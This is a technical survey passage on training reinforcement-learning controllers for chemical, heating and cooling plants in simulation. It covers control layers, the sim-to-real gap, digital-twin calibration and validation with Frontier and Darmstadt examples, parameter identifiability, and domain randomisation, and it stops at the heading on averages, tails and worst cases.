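# Simulation-trained reinforcement learning for safety-critical plants: domain randomisation, model-based and offline methods, digital twins and rare-event risk

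## Why plant controllers are trained away from the plant

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a control rule, called a policy, by trying actions, receiving a numerical reward for each, and shifting towards the actions that earn higher rewards. Researchers have applied it to chemical reactors, heating networks, power grids and fusion devices, where the policy opens valves, sets heater power or drives magnet coils. Learning by trial and error on a real plant can be dangerous, because a reactor that overheats even once may wreck equipment or injure people. Engineers therefore train most of these controllers in a simulation, in a model fitted to data or on old operating records, and then move the finished policy to the hardware.

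### A distillation column and its layers of control

A distillation column separates a liquid mixture by boiling point. Feed enters partway up a tall vessel. A reboiler at the bottom boils some of the liquid, and the vapour rises through a stack of trays to a condenser at the top. Part of the condensed liquid runs back down as reflux. The lighter component collects at the top and the heavier one at the bottom. An operator or controller must hold the purity of both products and the liquid level at each end, or the reboiler may run dry or the column flood. Purity is slow to analyse, so many plants monitor the temperature of a chosen tray instead, since a mixture's boiling point depends on its composition.

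*Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) uses Column A, a standard academic simulation with 40 stages. Its state is described by 82 numbers, made up of 41 compositions and 41 amounts of liquid. Two simple controllers hold the levels, which leaves the reflux and the boil-up (the vapour leaving the reboiler) as the inputs that set the two purities. The loops controlling these purities interfere with each other. Engineers express this interference as a relative gain, which is the effect of one input on its own product with the other loop switched off, divided by the same effect with the other loop working perfectly. The relative gain is 1 for independent loops and about 36 for Column A. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Process Control* (2020) treats a similar two-product column as ill-conditioned, meaning that some combinations of the two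 inputs affect the products strongly and others hardly at all.

The lowest layer of control on such a plant consists of PID controllers, each of which compares one measurement with its target, the setpoint. Brandner and Lucia (2025), in *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*, write the rule as

$$u_k = u_{ss} + K_P\, e_k + K_I \sum e_k\, \Delta t + K_D\, \dot{e}_k$$

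Here $u_k$ is the control input at sample $k$, $u_{ss}$ is the input that would hold the process at its setpoint in steady operation, and $e_k$ is the error. The three gains $K$ weight the present error, its sum over time and its rate of change, with signs chosen so that the correction opposes the error. In most chemical processes, $K_D$ is set to zero. Loops can also be nested. In a jacketed reactor, a slow outer loop measures the reactor temperature and sets the jacket temperature setpoint for a fast inner loop.

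Model predictive control (MPC) looks ahead and accounts directly for limits such as a maximum temperature, which a PID loop does not. At every sample, it uses a model of the plant to find the sequence of inputs that minimises an objective function over a short horizon without breaking the limits. It applies the first input, then repeats the calculation from the next measurement. In *GPU-Accelerated Direct Transcription-Based Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026), the controller of a simulated 32-tray column plans 180 seconds ahead in 2-second steps, so each solution contains 90 future reflux settings, of which only the first is applied. On Column A, Rosenthal's MPC accumulated much less composition error than well-tuned PID loops near the normal operating point (0.122 against 0.836 mole-fraction minutes), but no single set of MPC weights performed best both there and at other feed conditions.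 Such weaknesses make RL attractive, because one neural network can respond differently in different operating regions and needs very little computing time once trained.

Above these loops, software or people choose the setpoints, often for economic reasons. Operators also start and stop equipment and can take over by hand. Alarms alert them when a measurement crosses a limit. Interlocks act without operators. If the reboiler level falls too low, for example, an interlock stops the bottoms pump, whatever the controller commands. The last automatic layer is the safety instrumented system, which has its own sensors, logic and valves so that a fault in the control computer cannot disable it. On a column, it might shut off the steam when the pressure climbs too high. Standards grade such systems by safety integrity level, a band for how often they may fail. These protective functions do not improve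 product quality or reduce fuel cost, and a learned controller normally has no control over them.

RL can be used at several levels of this stack. Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*, analyse a policy that ran the heating network of a research factory in Darmstadt, with two combined heat and power units, a gas boiler and heat storage. Every 180 seconds the policy decided which units should run and at which of two setpoints. The existing programmable controller still sequenced the pumps and valves and regulated temperatures. If the temperature in the middle of the buffer tank left the production-mode band of 45 to 85 °C, the old rule-based controller took over until the temperature returned to that band. This fallback controller provides weaker protection than a safety instrumented system because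 it shares equipment with the control system it backs up.

### The learning problem

RL divides time into steps. At step $t$ the plant is in a state $s_t$, which includes everything that affects what happens next. In Column A, the state is all 82 numbers. The controller receives only an observation $o_t$, the readings from the plant's sensors. In the Darmstadt network, for example, each storage tank has three thermometers, too few to determine how much heat it holds. The controller then takes an action $a_t$, the plant moves to a new state with probability $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, and the controller receives a reward $r_t$ for the step. A policy $\pi$ maps observations to actions, or a history of observations to actions when a single set of readings leaves out too much of the state.

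An episode is one run from a starting state to a stopping point. In *Synthesizing Chemical Plant Operation Procedures* (2019), an episode is 30 minutes of a simulated plant recovering from a malfunction, with one action a minute. The reward for each minute is $\max(0,\, 1 - 50\,|x_t - \sigma|)$, where $x_t$ is a sensor reading and $\sigma$ is its normal value. The maximum total is therefore 30, and any minute with a deviation of 0.02 or more scores zero. Other designers subtract a penalty for abrupt valve movements, or add up fuel costs and penalties for delivering heat late.

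The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, with later ones scaled down by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{t}\, r_t\right]$$

where $T$ is the number of steps and the expectation averages over starting states, disturbances, sensor noise and any randomness in the policy itself. Many algorithms also estimate $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$, the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on.

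The discount factor determines how far ahead the controller plans. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a step of 180 seconds, a day contains 480 steps and $0.99^{480}$ is about 0.008, so a saving that arrives a day later counts for less than one per cent of the same saving now. The Darmstadt policy failed to exploit the daily cycle in electricity prices, and Lademann and colleagues suspect an unsuitable discount factor, missing forecasts and the weighting of the rewards.

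### What exploration would cost on a live plant

The policy is usually a neural network with adjustable parameters $\theta$. Many algorithms improve it by small steps in the direction that raises the expected return, $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \nabla_\theta J(\theta)$, where $\alpha$ is the step size. The algorithm cannot calculate this direction on an unknown plant, so it has to estimate it from runs. It needs many of them because they are noisy and rewards may arrive long after the actions that earned them. Some algorithms need even more runs because they discard their data after each update, since it describes the previous policy.

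The controller's ignorance also leads it to take poor actions. A controller that has always kept the reflux high has no evidence about low reflux, so the algorithm adds randomness to its actions. For example, the network may output the mean and spread of a distribution, from which the controller draws its action. Some of these actions will be worse than what the operators already do, but without worse actions the data would contain no contrast to learn from.

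Brandner and Lucia's experiment on a simulated polymerisation reactor shows how badly agents can perform even after training. They trained 288 agents to set the feed and the cooling temperatures directly, and tested each on 50 batches. Only 58 finished every batch within the five hours allowed. Of those, only two broke the process limits in fewer than 5% of the states they passed through, and the better one did so in 1.54%. These figures exclude anything the agents did to the simulated reactor while learning. The comparison also favours the paper's own method, in which the network only picks the parameters of a hand-written operating recipe and its PID loops. Agents trained that way broke no limits in the test batches, so part of the problem is giving agents direct control. Even the recipe agents needed up to 40,000 training iterations before they settled.

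Training time is another reason to train controllers away from the plant. In *PC-Gym*, a set of simulated process-control problems, Bloor, Torraca and colleagues (2024) gave each algorithm 50,000 steps, which they considered a large number for tasks of that size. The table shows how long those steps would take in plant time for their stirred-tank reactor and extraction column, and for two other plants with known control intervals.

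| Plant | One step | Plant time for 50,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Stirred-tank reactor (Bloor and colleagues) | 25 s | 14.5 days |
| Heating network (Lademann and colleagues) | 180 s | 104 days |
| Distillation column, setpoint layer (Rosenthal) | 5 min | 174 days |
| Extraction column (Bloor and colleagues) | 1 h | 5.7 years |

These figures rule out training on the slower plants. The stirred tank would need a fortnight, which is a tolerable commissioning period, but the controller would spend it sending exploratory cooling commands to a reactor that can become unstable, and much of the product would be off specification. The fortnight would also yield only one training run, and designers usually do more. A search over 288 runs, as many as in Brandner and Lucia's, would take more than eleven years at that pace. That estimate excludes resets, which are instant in a simulator, while a real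 column needs hours to settle after an upset.

Live training does happen where actions are quick and mistakes have minor consequences. *Contraction Metric Based Safe Reinforcement Learning Force Control for a Hydraulic Actuator* (2026) reports a policy that learned on the rig to adjust the gains of a PI controller. It tracked the target force better than a simulation-only policy on every test signal except the one at 0.5 Hz, where the two were about equal. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) finds that training on real equipment is rare and mostly confined to low-risk settings such as building energy management. The hydraulic result also shows that plants that avoid live training can lose some accuracy, even with a precise model.

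### Three substitutes

The most common substitute for the plant is a simulator built from physical equations. It becomes a digital twin when engineers match it to a particular plant and keep updating it with that plant's data. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (2026), the agents trained for 200 episodes in a digital twin of a house. They let one bedroom fall as much as 2 °C below the comfort limit in the simulated winter, without affecting any real occupants. The best agent was then transferred to the real building. Some designers train across many simulators with randomly drawn parameters, which is called domain randomisation. Either way, the simulator needs measurements from the plant for calibration and a description of the local control logic, which manufacturers often don't release. The model of the Darmstadt network came within 6% of the measured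 electrical energy and 5% of the measured gas over two days. But several of its fitted parameters reached the limits of their permitted ranges, which suggests that the fit was compensating for something missing from the equations.

Model-based RL replaces the hand-built equations with a dynamics model learned from data, and trains or plans using that model. It needs plant data from varied operating conditions. If PID loops held a distillation column steady for a year, the records contain very little information about how the column responds to a large change in reflux.

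Offline RL learns a policy from a fixed set of past observations, without any trial and error, as *HOFLON* (2025) does for process start-ups and product grade changes. Its characteristic problem is distributional shift, in which the new policy may prefer actions that the operators never took. No trials are available to correct an over-optimistic estimate of where those actions lead. Ideally, the records would include some poor operation, but well-run plants try to avoid it.

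### The reality gap

The real plant differs from whichever of these sources a policy learned from. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) locates the differences between simulation and hardware in four places, and its scheme needs little change to apply to plants.

The dynamics differ when the equations leave out a phenomenon, when a parameter is wrong, when the numerical integration is too coarse, or when the equipment degrades, for example as heat exchangers foul and catalysts age. Sensing differs because simulated noise is usually well-behaved and independent from one reading to the next, while real instruments drift, lag and fail. Actuation covers everything between the command and its effect, such as valves that stick, rate limits and filters hidden in a supplier's firmware. System design, the least obvious place, includes communication delays, mismatched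 sampling rates and protective functions that the simulator lacks. In the Darmstadt case, for example, the training reward included a term for the end of an episode, but on the real network a breach of the temperature limits brings in the fallback controller, after which the policy resumes. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (Da, Turnau and colleagues, 2025) instead divides the subject by observation, action, transition and reward, so a mismatched reward, which Aljalbout and colleagues file under system design, has its own category.

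For the dynamics, Aljalbout and colleagues define the gap as

$$G_{dyn} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim real}\left[ D\big(p_{sim}(\cdot \mid s,a)\,\|\,p_{real}(\cdot \mid s,a)\big)\right]$$

where $D$ measures how far apart the two predictions of the next state lie. They keep this distinct from the performance gap of a given policy, $G_{perf}(\pi) = |J_{sim}(\pi) - J_{real}(\pi)|$. The two need not move together. A robust policy may lose little in a poor simulator's company, and a policy that has found a profitable error in a good simulator may lose a great deal. Optimisation makes the second outcome more likely than it sounds, because training rewards any action that scores well, including one that scores well only because an equation is wrong.

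The gap between simulated and real performance was large in Darmstadt. Over 90 simulated days, the policy supplied heat at 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, against 8.8 for the rule-based controller. Over three days on the real network, its heat cost 8.6 cents against 8.3, and it fell short of the target supply temperature by 3.5 K, compared with 0.9 K in simulation and 1.1 K for the rule-based controller. Three days of data from unequal starting temperatures are not enough to establish how much performance was lost, although the temperature shortfall is hard to attribute to chance. The policy remained stable throughout.

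Results like these help answer one question, which is whether a simulation-trained controller works on the hardware in ordinary conditions. A few days or weeks of operation can provide much of the answer, and learned controllers have run for longer than that on plants including a distillation column at the Japanese firm ENEOS Materials.

The other question is how the controller behaves in rare conditions, which the quantities defined above do little to answer. $J$ is an average over episodes, and $G_{dyn}$ an average over the states that the real plant visits, so a state that the plant enters once in ten years barely affects either. Training is also unlikely to include such a state. The stirred-tank run of 50,000 steps covers 14.5 days of operation. If the simulator produces disturbances as often as the plant does, a hazard that occurs once in ten years has about a 0.4% chance of occurring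 in that run, and only if the simulator models it.

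## How a digital twin is built, calibrated and checked

Engineers set an offline simulator's equations and parameters once, and it then runs with no connection to the plant. The US National Academies, in *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024), expect a digital twin to mimic the structure, context and behaviour of one particular system, take in fresh data from it, predict beyond those data, and inform decisions. Measurements therefore correct the model, and the model's predictions change how people or controllers run the plant. The name dates from about 2010, but MPC already joined a model to live data in a loop of this kind, and weather forecasters have long corrected their models with observations.

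RL agents usually train in a frozen copy of a twin. Under the National Academies' definition, that copy is an offline simulator, not a twin. It starts to go out of date as soon as engineers make it.

The National Academies also require three kinds of check. Verification tests whether the code solves its equations correctly. Validation measures how closely the model matches the real system for an intended use, so a twin may be good enough to forecast a site's energy bill but unfit for training a controller. Uncertainty quantification estimates a range for each prediction and how much of that range comes from sensor noise, uncertain parameters or missing physics. All three must continue while the twin is in use, because the plant, its sensors and the decisions at stake change. The full report, *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024), finds no common standard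 for reporting such checks. Many of the experts its committee heard thought publicity about digital twins had outrun the evidence of success.

### From conservation laws to a running model

Most physical models start from conservation laws. For a block of computer servers cooled by liquid, the energy balance is

$$C\,\frac{dT}{dt} = P - G(\dot m)\,(T - T_f)$$

where $T$ is the temperature of the servers, $C$ their heat capacity, $P$ the heat they generate and $T_f$ the temperature of the coolant. $G$ measures how readily heat passes into the coolant, and it depends on the flow rate $\dot m$. Similar balances of mass and pressure determine the flows.

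Brewer, Wojda and colleagues built a model of this type for Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that draws about 27 MW at its peak (*A Digital Twin Framework for Liquid-cooled Supercomputers as Demonstrated at Exascale*, 2024). Heat leaves the machine through three water loops. In the first, 25 cooling distribution units pump coolant through the racks, with about three racks to a unit. Heat exchangers pass the heat to a primary loop, and from there to a loop with five cooling towers. *Object Model Analysis of a Supercomputer with Digital Twin* (2026) describes the model as solving for the conservation of mass, pressure and energy from the towers to the rack-level units. Its inputs are the heat load on each distribution unit and the outdoor wet-bulb temperature, which is the lowest temperature that evaporative cooling can reach. Every 15 seconds of simulated time, it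 produces 317 outputs, including temperatures, pressures, flows and pump power.

Even a physical model contains fitted formulas. *LC-Opt* (Naug, Guillen and colleagues, 2025) turns the Frontier model into an RL training environment. Its simulated cooling tower delivers water at the wet-bulb temperature plus a margin, which is calculated from a polynomial with empirical coefficients. A polynomial can be badly wrong outside the range of the data it was fitted to, so this part of the model deserves no more trust in unusual weather than a purely statistical model would.

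The alternative is to learn the whole model from operating data. According to Brewer and colleagues, such models are fast enough for real-time use but often extrapolate poorly, whereas physical simulations take longer to develop and run but can represent equipment that does not exist yet.

A policy sends commands to pumps and valves through existing control loops, so the twin needs to model those loops as well as the equations of the process. For Frontier, the team modelled the PID loops that set pump speeds and the rules that bring pumps and towers into and out of service. They copied the tuning from the physical controllers where they could get it and fitted the rest to recorded data. They assumed that both pumps in a distribution unit always run at the same speed, and modelled the controls only from the point where automatic operation begins, which leaves out start-up.

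Sensors also need a model, usually $y_t = h(x_t) + \text{bias} + \text{noise}$, where $h$ picks out the part of the plant's state $x_t$ that the instrument measures. For slow instruments, the model also needs a lag. How often a sensor reports limits later checks. Frontier recorded the distribution units every 15 seconds but the power of the large facility pumps only every ten minutes, which is too coarse to show how those pumps respond in the first minute after a sudden change of load.

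### Fitting the parameters

Some parameters come from data sheets, such as pump curves. Engineers have to estimate others, like the heat transfer of a partly fouled exchanger, from plant records. Least-squares calibration picks the parameters $\theta$ whose predictions $\hat y_t(\theta)$ lie closest to the measurements $y_t$:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{t=1}^{N} \left(\frac{y_t - \hat y_t(\theta)}{\sigma}\right)^2$$

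Here $\sigma$ is the typical size of the measurement error. This yields one best set of values and hides how many other sets would have done nearly as well. Bayesian calibration keeps them all and weights each by its plausibility. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, then

$$p(\theta \mid y_{1:N}) \;\propto\; p(\theta)\,\exp\left[-\frac{1}{2}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \left(\frac{y_t - \hat y_t(\theta)}{\sigma}\right)^2\right]$$

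where the prior $p(\theta)$ expresses what engineers knew beforehand, for instance that a heat transfer coefficient must be positive and is probably near its design value. A designer can then train or test a policy on many plausible plants.

Both formulas assume that the model's equations are correct. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes uncertainty about the parameters of a known model from structural uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the model has the right form. When the form is wrong, the errors are no longer independent, because the same missing effect pushes the predictions in the same direction hour after hour. The Bayesian formula still treats every reading as independent evidence, so it assigns high probability to parameter values that are really compensating for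 the missing effect, as probably happened in the Darmstadt heating model.

### Two models that fit the same records

Parameters are identifiable if different values would produce distinguishable data. They often can't be identified from a well-controlled plant's data, because the controller is designed to suppress the variation needed to estimate them.

Take a reactor whose temperature is $x_t$ degrees above its setpoint in minute $t$. The cooling valve is open $v_t$ percentage points beyond its usual position, and small random disturbances $w_t$ act on the temperature:

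$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t - b\,v_t + w_t$$

A proportional controller opens the valve by 5 points for every degree, so $v_t = 5x_t$. Substituting gives $x_{t+1} = (a - 5b)\,x_t + w_t$. The records depend on $a$ and $b$ only through $a - 5b$.

Model A has $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.08$, while Model B has $a = 1.1$ and $b = 0.12$. In both, $a - 5b = 0.5$, so they make identical predictions on these records and least squares cannot distinguish them. A year of extra data would give a more precise estimate of the 0.5 but still wouldn't separate the models. In the Bayesian version, any preference between them comes only from the prior. Without control, reactor A drifts back towards its setpoint, while any deviation in reactor B grows by 10% a minute. Suppose also that the valve can open only 10 points beyond its usual position, a limit it reaches at a deviation of 2 °C. The table shows how far each reactor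 is from its setpoint after ten minutes with no further disturbance.

| Starting condition | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 °C too hot, controller working | 0.001 °C | 0.001 °C |
| 1 °C too hot, valve stuck at its usual position | 0.35 °C | 2.6 °C |
| 15 °C too hot, controller working | 0.5 °C | 19.8 °C and rising |

In the last row, Model A recovers with the valve fully open most of the time. The temperature in Model B runs away because, above 12 °C, full cooling removes less heat than the reactor gains. If the random disturbances have a standard deviation of 0.1 °C, normal operation keeps the temperature within about 0.35 °C of the setpoint nearly all the time, so the records would not show this limit. A policy trained in Model A could learn to let the temperature climb before it acts, which could cause a runaway in reactor B.

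The example is simplified to make the tie exact. In real records, integral action, setpoint changes and valves at their limits all help to break the tie, but only weakly if the plant stays nearly steady. Engineers can break it directly by running deliberate tests. If they add 2 points to the valve opening at random moments, the next temperature falls by an extra 0.16 °C in reactor A and 0.24 °C in reactor B. With disturbances of the size assumed here, about 14 such additions would separate the two models by three standard errors. Temporarily changing the controller's gain would also work. Both tests slightly reduce product quality, which is one reason plant records seldom include them.

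### Synchronising the state and testing on held-out data

A calibrated model still needs to know where the plant is now. Few plants measure their whole state, so the twin estimates it by repeatedly predicting the next readings and correcting itself:

$$\hat x_t = \hat x_t^- + K\big(y_t - h(\hat x_t^-)\big)$$

Here $\hat x_t^-$ is the state the model predicted before the new measurement arrived, and $K$ sets how much weight the measurement gets relative to the prediction. In a heat store with three thermometers, this step infers the temperatures between them.

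Synchronisation can also make a poor model look accurate. A twin that corrects itself every 15 seconds may show tiny errors even though it would drift several degrees in an hour without corrections. An RL agent trains on long simulated runs without these corrections, so the twin should be tested in a free run. Engineers start the model from a known state, feed it only the outside inputs, and compare the result with data that they kept out of the calibration. Those data should come from different days or seasons, because readings taken minutes apart are nearly identical.

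The choice of statistic determines what the comparison can establish. Matching averages show that the heat and mass balances are about right over the test period, but show little about how quickly the plant responds. A signal's autocorrelation, its correlation with itself some time later, does carry information about speed, but it describes the plant and its present controller together. In the reactor example, both models have the same average, spread and autocorrelation (0.5 after one minute, 0.25 after two), so either model would pass all three checks even if it were wrong.

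Step responses are more useful for control because they isolate the effect of an action. Engineers change one input, then compare the delay, speed and final size of the response in the plant and the model. Adding a step of 2 points to the controller's valve command would eventually lower the temperature by 0.32 °C in reactor A and 0.48 °C in reactor B. A small step near the setpoint tests the model only around that temperature, so it would not show, for example, that a reaction speeds up sharply 20 °C higher.

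### What the Frontier comparison covered

Brewer and colleagues tested the cooling model in a free run on about 24 hours of data from 7 April 2024. Most of the outputs they compared followed the measurements reasonably well as the computing load changed. The model's power usage effectiveness (PUE), the energy used by the whole facility divided by the energy used by the computers, stayed within 1.4% of the measured value.

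That figure is less reassuring for training a controller, because computing accounts for 1 of the PUE and a cooling policy can change only the small remainder. If the true PUE were 1.05, an error of 1.4% would be about 0.015, or 29% of all the energy spent on cooling. The savings a policy aims for could easily be smaller than that.

The test had other limits. The team calculated the heat input from the measured flow and temperature change of the coolant, so some of the agreement in temperatures follows from conservation of energy alone. They do not say which days they used to tune the controllers, so it is unclear whether the test day was held out. Naug and colleagues refer to the public data file of the same date as a cold-day data set, and one cold day is weak evidence about cooling towers in hot weather.

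One clear mismatch was in the coolant supply temperature, which fluctuated more in the model than on the real machine, where the controls hold it close to its setpoint. Brewer and colleagues left the cause for further investigation. The mismatch matters for RL because the LC-Opt agents adjust the supply temperature setpoint, among other things, and an agent could earn reward by damping swings that do not occur on the real machine.

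The same team replayed 183 days of computing jobs, but mainly through the separate simulator of electrical power, so the replay does not count as six months of validation for the cooling model. The power simulator's error against measured power was 2.1% at idle, 4.7% during a standard benchmark and 3.1% at peak.

LC-Opt departed further from the tested model. Naug and colleagues added valves that divide the coolant between groups of servers, and a heat-load formula that they adjust to make the control problem harder. In a simulated installation with two towers and five cabinets, their best policy kept the servers between 20 and 40 °C for 95.6% of the time, against 76.9% for a rule-based controller, and used 13% less cooling tower power. Much of the benefit seems to depend on the new valves. With conventional tower control, an agent that could move the valves kept the servers in range 77.1%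 of the time, compared with 64.9% for one that could not. The original model had no such valves, so the comparison with Frontier could not have tested them. The paper's appendix describes the twin as validated but gives no error figures for the modified version. Naug and colleagues plan trials on a smaller physical cooling rig, then a period in which the policy's decisions are only logged, before it controls any part of a working data centre. For now, LC-Opt is useful for comparing algorithms, but its energy savings cannot yet be treated as forecasts for Frontier.

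The two-day check of the Darmstadt model compared only electricity and gas totals, so it gave little warning of the later shortfall in supply temperature.

### Ageing equipment and learned corrections

As equipment ages or technicians replace sensors, engineers can re-estimate the affected parameters on a schedule or continuously. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues describe work by Zhang and Li in which an RL agent kept adjusting the parameters of an MPC model to follow changes such as catalyst deactivation.

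Such updates can attribute a change to the wrong component. Suppose an exchanger transfers 1,000 kW across a temperature difference of 10 K, and the thermometers start to show 11 K at the same load. Either fouling has cut the exchanger's heat-transfer coefficient by 9%, or one thermometer is off by 1 K. The twin can match the readings equally well under either explanation, so someone has to check the thermometers. Updating the twin also doesn't change a policy already trained in it, so engineers need to test the old policy in the updated twin and may have to retrain it.

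Re-estimation works only if some parameter setting can reproduce the plant. When none can, engineers can learn a correction from data. A residual model adds a learned term $g_\phi$ to the physical prediction $f$:

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t; \theta) + g_\phi(x_t, u_t)$$

Here $u_t$ stands for the control inputs, and training fits $g_\phi$ to the physical model's errors. This correction can repair errors that recur in well-recorded conditions, such as heat loss through a poorly insulated pipe, but not errors that don't show up in the records. For example, if the real reactor is B and the engineers chose Model A, the physical model's errors under normal control are pure noise, so a residual network has nothing to learn. An unrestricted correction can also create or destroy heat in the model. One remedy is to learn a quantity inside the energy balance, such as how $G$ varies with flow, so that energy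 is still conserved. The National Academies consider it productive to combine physics with learned models but find important gaps in the theory.

A learned actuator model corrects only the difference between what the controller commands and what the equipment delivers. In the best-known example, *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo and colleagues (2019) trained a network to predict the torque at each joint of a four-legged robot from the recent history of position errors and joint speeds. They inserted the network between the policy and the simulated body because the real motors and springs were hard to describe with equations. In *ASAP*, He, Gao and colleagues (2025) ran simulation-trained policies on a humanoid robot, used the recorded motion to learn a correction to the simulator's commands, and continued training in the corrected simulator. On the physical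 robot, they limited the correction to the ankles because correcting the whole body would have needed much more data.

The same approach suits a valve that sticks or responds late, provided that a position sensor or flow meter records what the valve did. If the only measurement is a downstream temperature, the network may also learn to compensate for errors in the process model, and those errors will return when the process moves to different conditions. Even a perfect valve model would not correct a wrong reaction rate.

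### Fidelity and speed

More detail usually makes a simulator slower. Aljalbout and colleagues note that even with the same equations, smaller time steps or more accurate integration take more computing time. For Frontier, Brewer and colleagues modelled each component as a whole instead of resolving the water flow in three dimensions. Simulating a day takes about nine minutes with the cooling model and three without it.

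That is 160 times faster than real time, which is fast enough for studying a few scenarios but slow for RL. The LC-Opt agents that control the server cabinets trained for two million steps. If each step covered 15 seconds, that would be 347 days of operation, which the full twin would take about 52 hours to simulate. A search over 288 training runs, like Brandner and Lucia's, would take around 625 days on one processor. Parallel machines shorten the wait but do not reduce the total amount of computing. LC-Opt reduces it by training on a much smaller installation than the real one, but this makes it necessary to show that its policies still work at full size.

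Another option is a surrogate, a fast model trained to reproduce the slow one's output. It has the original's errors as well as its own, and the policy can exploit either. Generating its training data also takes many runs of the slow model, and the National Academies find that many papers don't properly report this computation. A sensible compromise is to train the policy in the fast model, then replay it in the slow one and examine the states where the two models' results differ.

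How detailed a digital twin should be depends on the decision it supports. For a controller that changes setpoints every five minutes, the twin needs to model the delay before cooler water reaches the servers, but not pressure waves in the pipes. If extra detail makes each run ten times slower, the designer can complete only a tenth as many training runs and test scenarios in the same time, and may learn less about the policy even though each run is more accurate.

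## Domain randomisation

Calibration often leaves engineers with several plausible models of the plant. Reactors A and B in the previous section fitted the same records, yet a policy trained only in A could have caused a runaway in B. Domain randomisation addresses this uncertainty by repeatedly drawing the simulator's parameters at random, so that a single policy has to work on thousands of slightly different plants. The designer hopes the real plant behaves like one of them. The method comes from robotics, and most of the failure counts still come from robots. Aljalbout and colleagues trace one of its earliest uses to drone navigation.

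### The objective and the training loop

Let $\xi$ be the list of uncertain parameters, such as a heat-transfer coefficient and a valve delay. Let $J_\xi(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ in a simulator with those values. The designer chooses a distribution $\nu$ over $\xi$, and training looks for the policy with the best average:

$$\pi_{DR} = \arg\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\nu}\big[J_\xi(\pi)\big]$$

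This is not the same as training in one simulator with average parameters, because a policy can do well on the average plant and badly at both ends of the range. The training loop has five steps:

1. Draw $\xi$ from $\nu$ and load it into the simulator.
2. Draw a starting state for the episode.
3. Run the policy for one episode, adding sensor noise and disturbances along the way, and record the observations, actions and rewards.
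4. After a batch of episodes, adjust the policy to raise the average return over the batch.
5. Repeat until the return stops improving, then test the policy on fresh draws.

*Efficiently Learning Robust Torque-based Locomotion Through Reinforcement with Model-Based Supervision* (2026) follows this pattern for a walking robot, drawing a new robot model, starting state and actuation delay for every episode. In the basic version, the policy receives only the sensor readings, not $\xi$, so it has to choose actions that work reasonably well on every plant that could have produced those readings.

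### What to vary on a plant

The table gives illustrative ranges for a cooled reactor.

| What varies | Example | When to redraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Physical coefficients | Heat transfer at 60–100% of its clean value | Each episode |
| Delays | 0–30 s between a valve command and the change in flow | Each episode |
| Sensor errors | Thermometer bias of up to 1 °C, plus noise | Bias each episode, noise each reading |
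| Actuator limits | Maximum cooling flow at 80–100% of its rated value | Each episode |
| Disturbances | Changes in feed temperature and concentration | During the episode |
| Starting states | Normal operation, start-up and partial upsets | Each episode |

Drawing each parameter independently can produce simulated plants that could not exist. Fouling in a heat exchanger, for instance, reduces both heat transfer and water flow, so the two should fall together. *One Net to Rule Them All* (Ferede, Blaha and colleagues, 2025) handles a similar link in training controllers for racing drones. It draws one shared value for how strongly the four propellers roll the drone, then lets each propeller differ from it slightly.

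How often parameters are redrawn also matters. In *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026), redrawing the background and camera position for every video frame, instead of every episode, improved success on physical robots by roughly 3–8%. Such frequent redrawing suits visual clutter but not a heat-transfer coefficient, which changes over weeks. If the coefficient jumped every few seconds in training, a policy could never learn to identify a fouled exchanger from the exchanger's recent behaviour.

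Designers can find out which parameters matter by leaving one group at a time out of the randomisation. *Autonomous Obstacle Removal for Excavators through Policy Learning with Particle Simulation* (2026) did this in simulation. Success fell below 70% when training no longer varied the soil or the obstacles, and to about 80% when it no longer varied the camera. This method cannot reveal a parameter that both the training and test simulators omit.

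### Choosing the distribution

The simplest method samples each parameter from a fixed uniform range, based on data sheets and engineers' judgement. It needs no plant data, but someone has to guess how wide each range should be. Narrow ranges may exclude the real plant's values, while heavy randomisation can destabilise training, as Da and colleagues note.

Automatic domain randomisation, which OpenAI developed for a robot hand, removes some of the guesswork in choosing parameter ranges. Training starts with every parameter at a single value. The algorithm regularly tests the policy with one parameter at the edge of its current range, widening the range if the policy does well and narrowing it if the policy does badly. This requires a success threshold and a lot of simulation but no hardware data, so the final ranges depend on what the policy can handle and may have little to do with how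 much the plant varies.

If operating records exist, designers can fit the distribution to them. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, write this as a maximum-likelihood problem:

$$\hat\nu = \arg\max_\nu \sum_t \log \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\nu}\big[p_\xi(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\big]$$

Here $p_\xi(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$ is the probability, under simulator $\xi$, of a transition recorded on the plant. The analysis assumes that $\nu$ is Gaussian, so the fit yields a mean and a covariance. It covers DROPO, which uses a gradient-free optimiser, so the simulator can be a black box. BayesSim trains a network to estimate a distribution over the parameters from recorded runs, and DROID tunes them to match a single human demonstration. None of the three needs new trials of the policy. Other methods, such as SimOpt, run the policy on the hardware,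 refit the distribution and train again. On a plant, this would put a partly trained policy in control of live equipment.

### Averages, tails and worst cases

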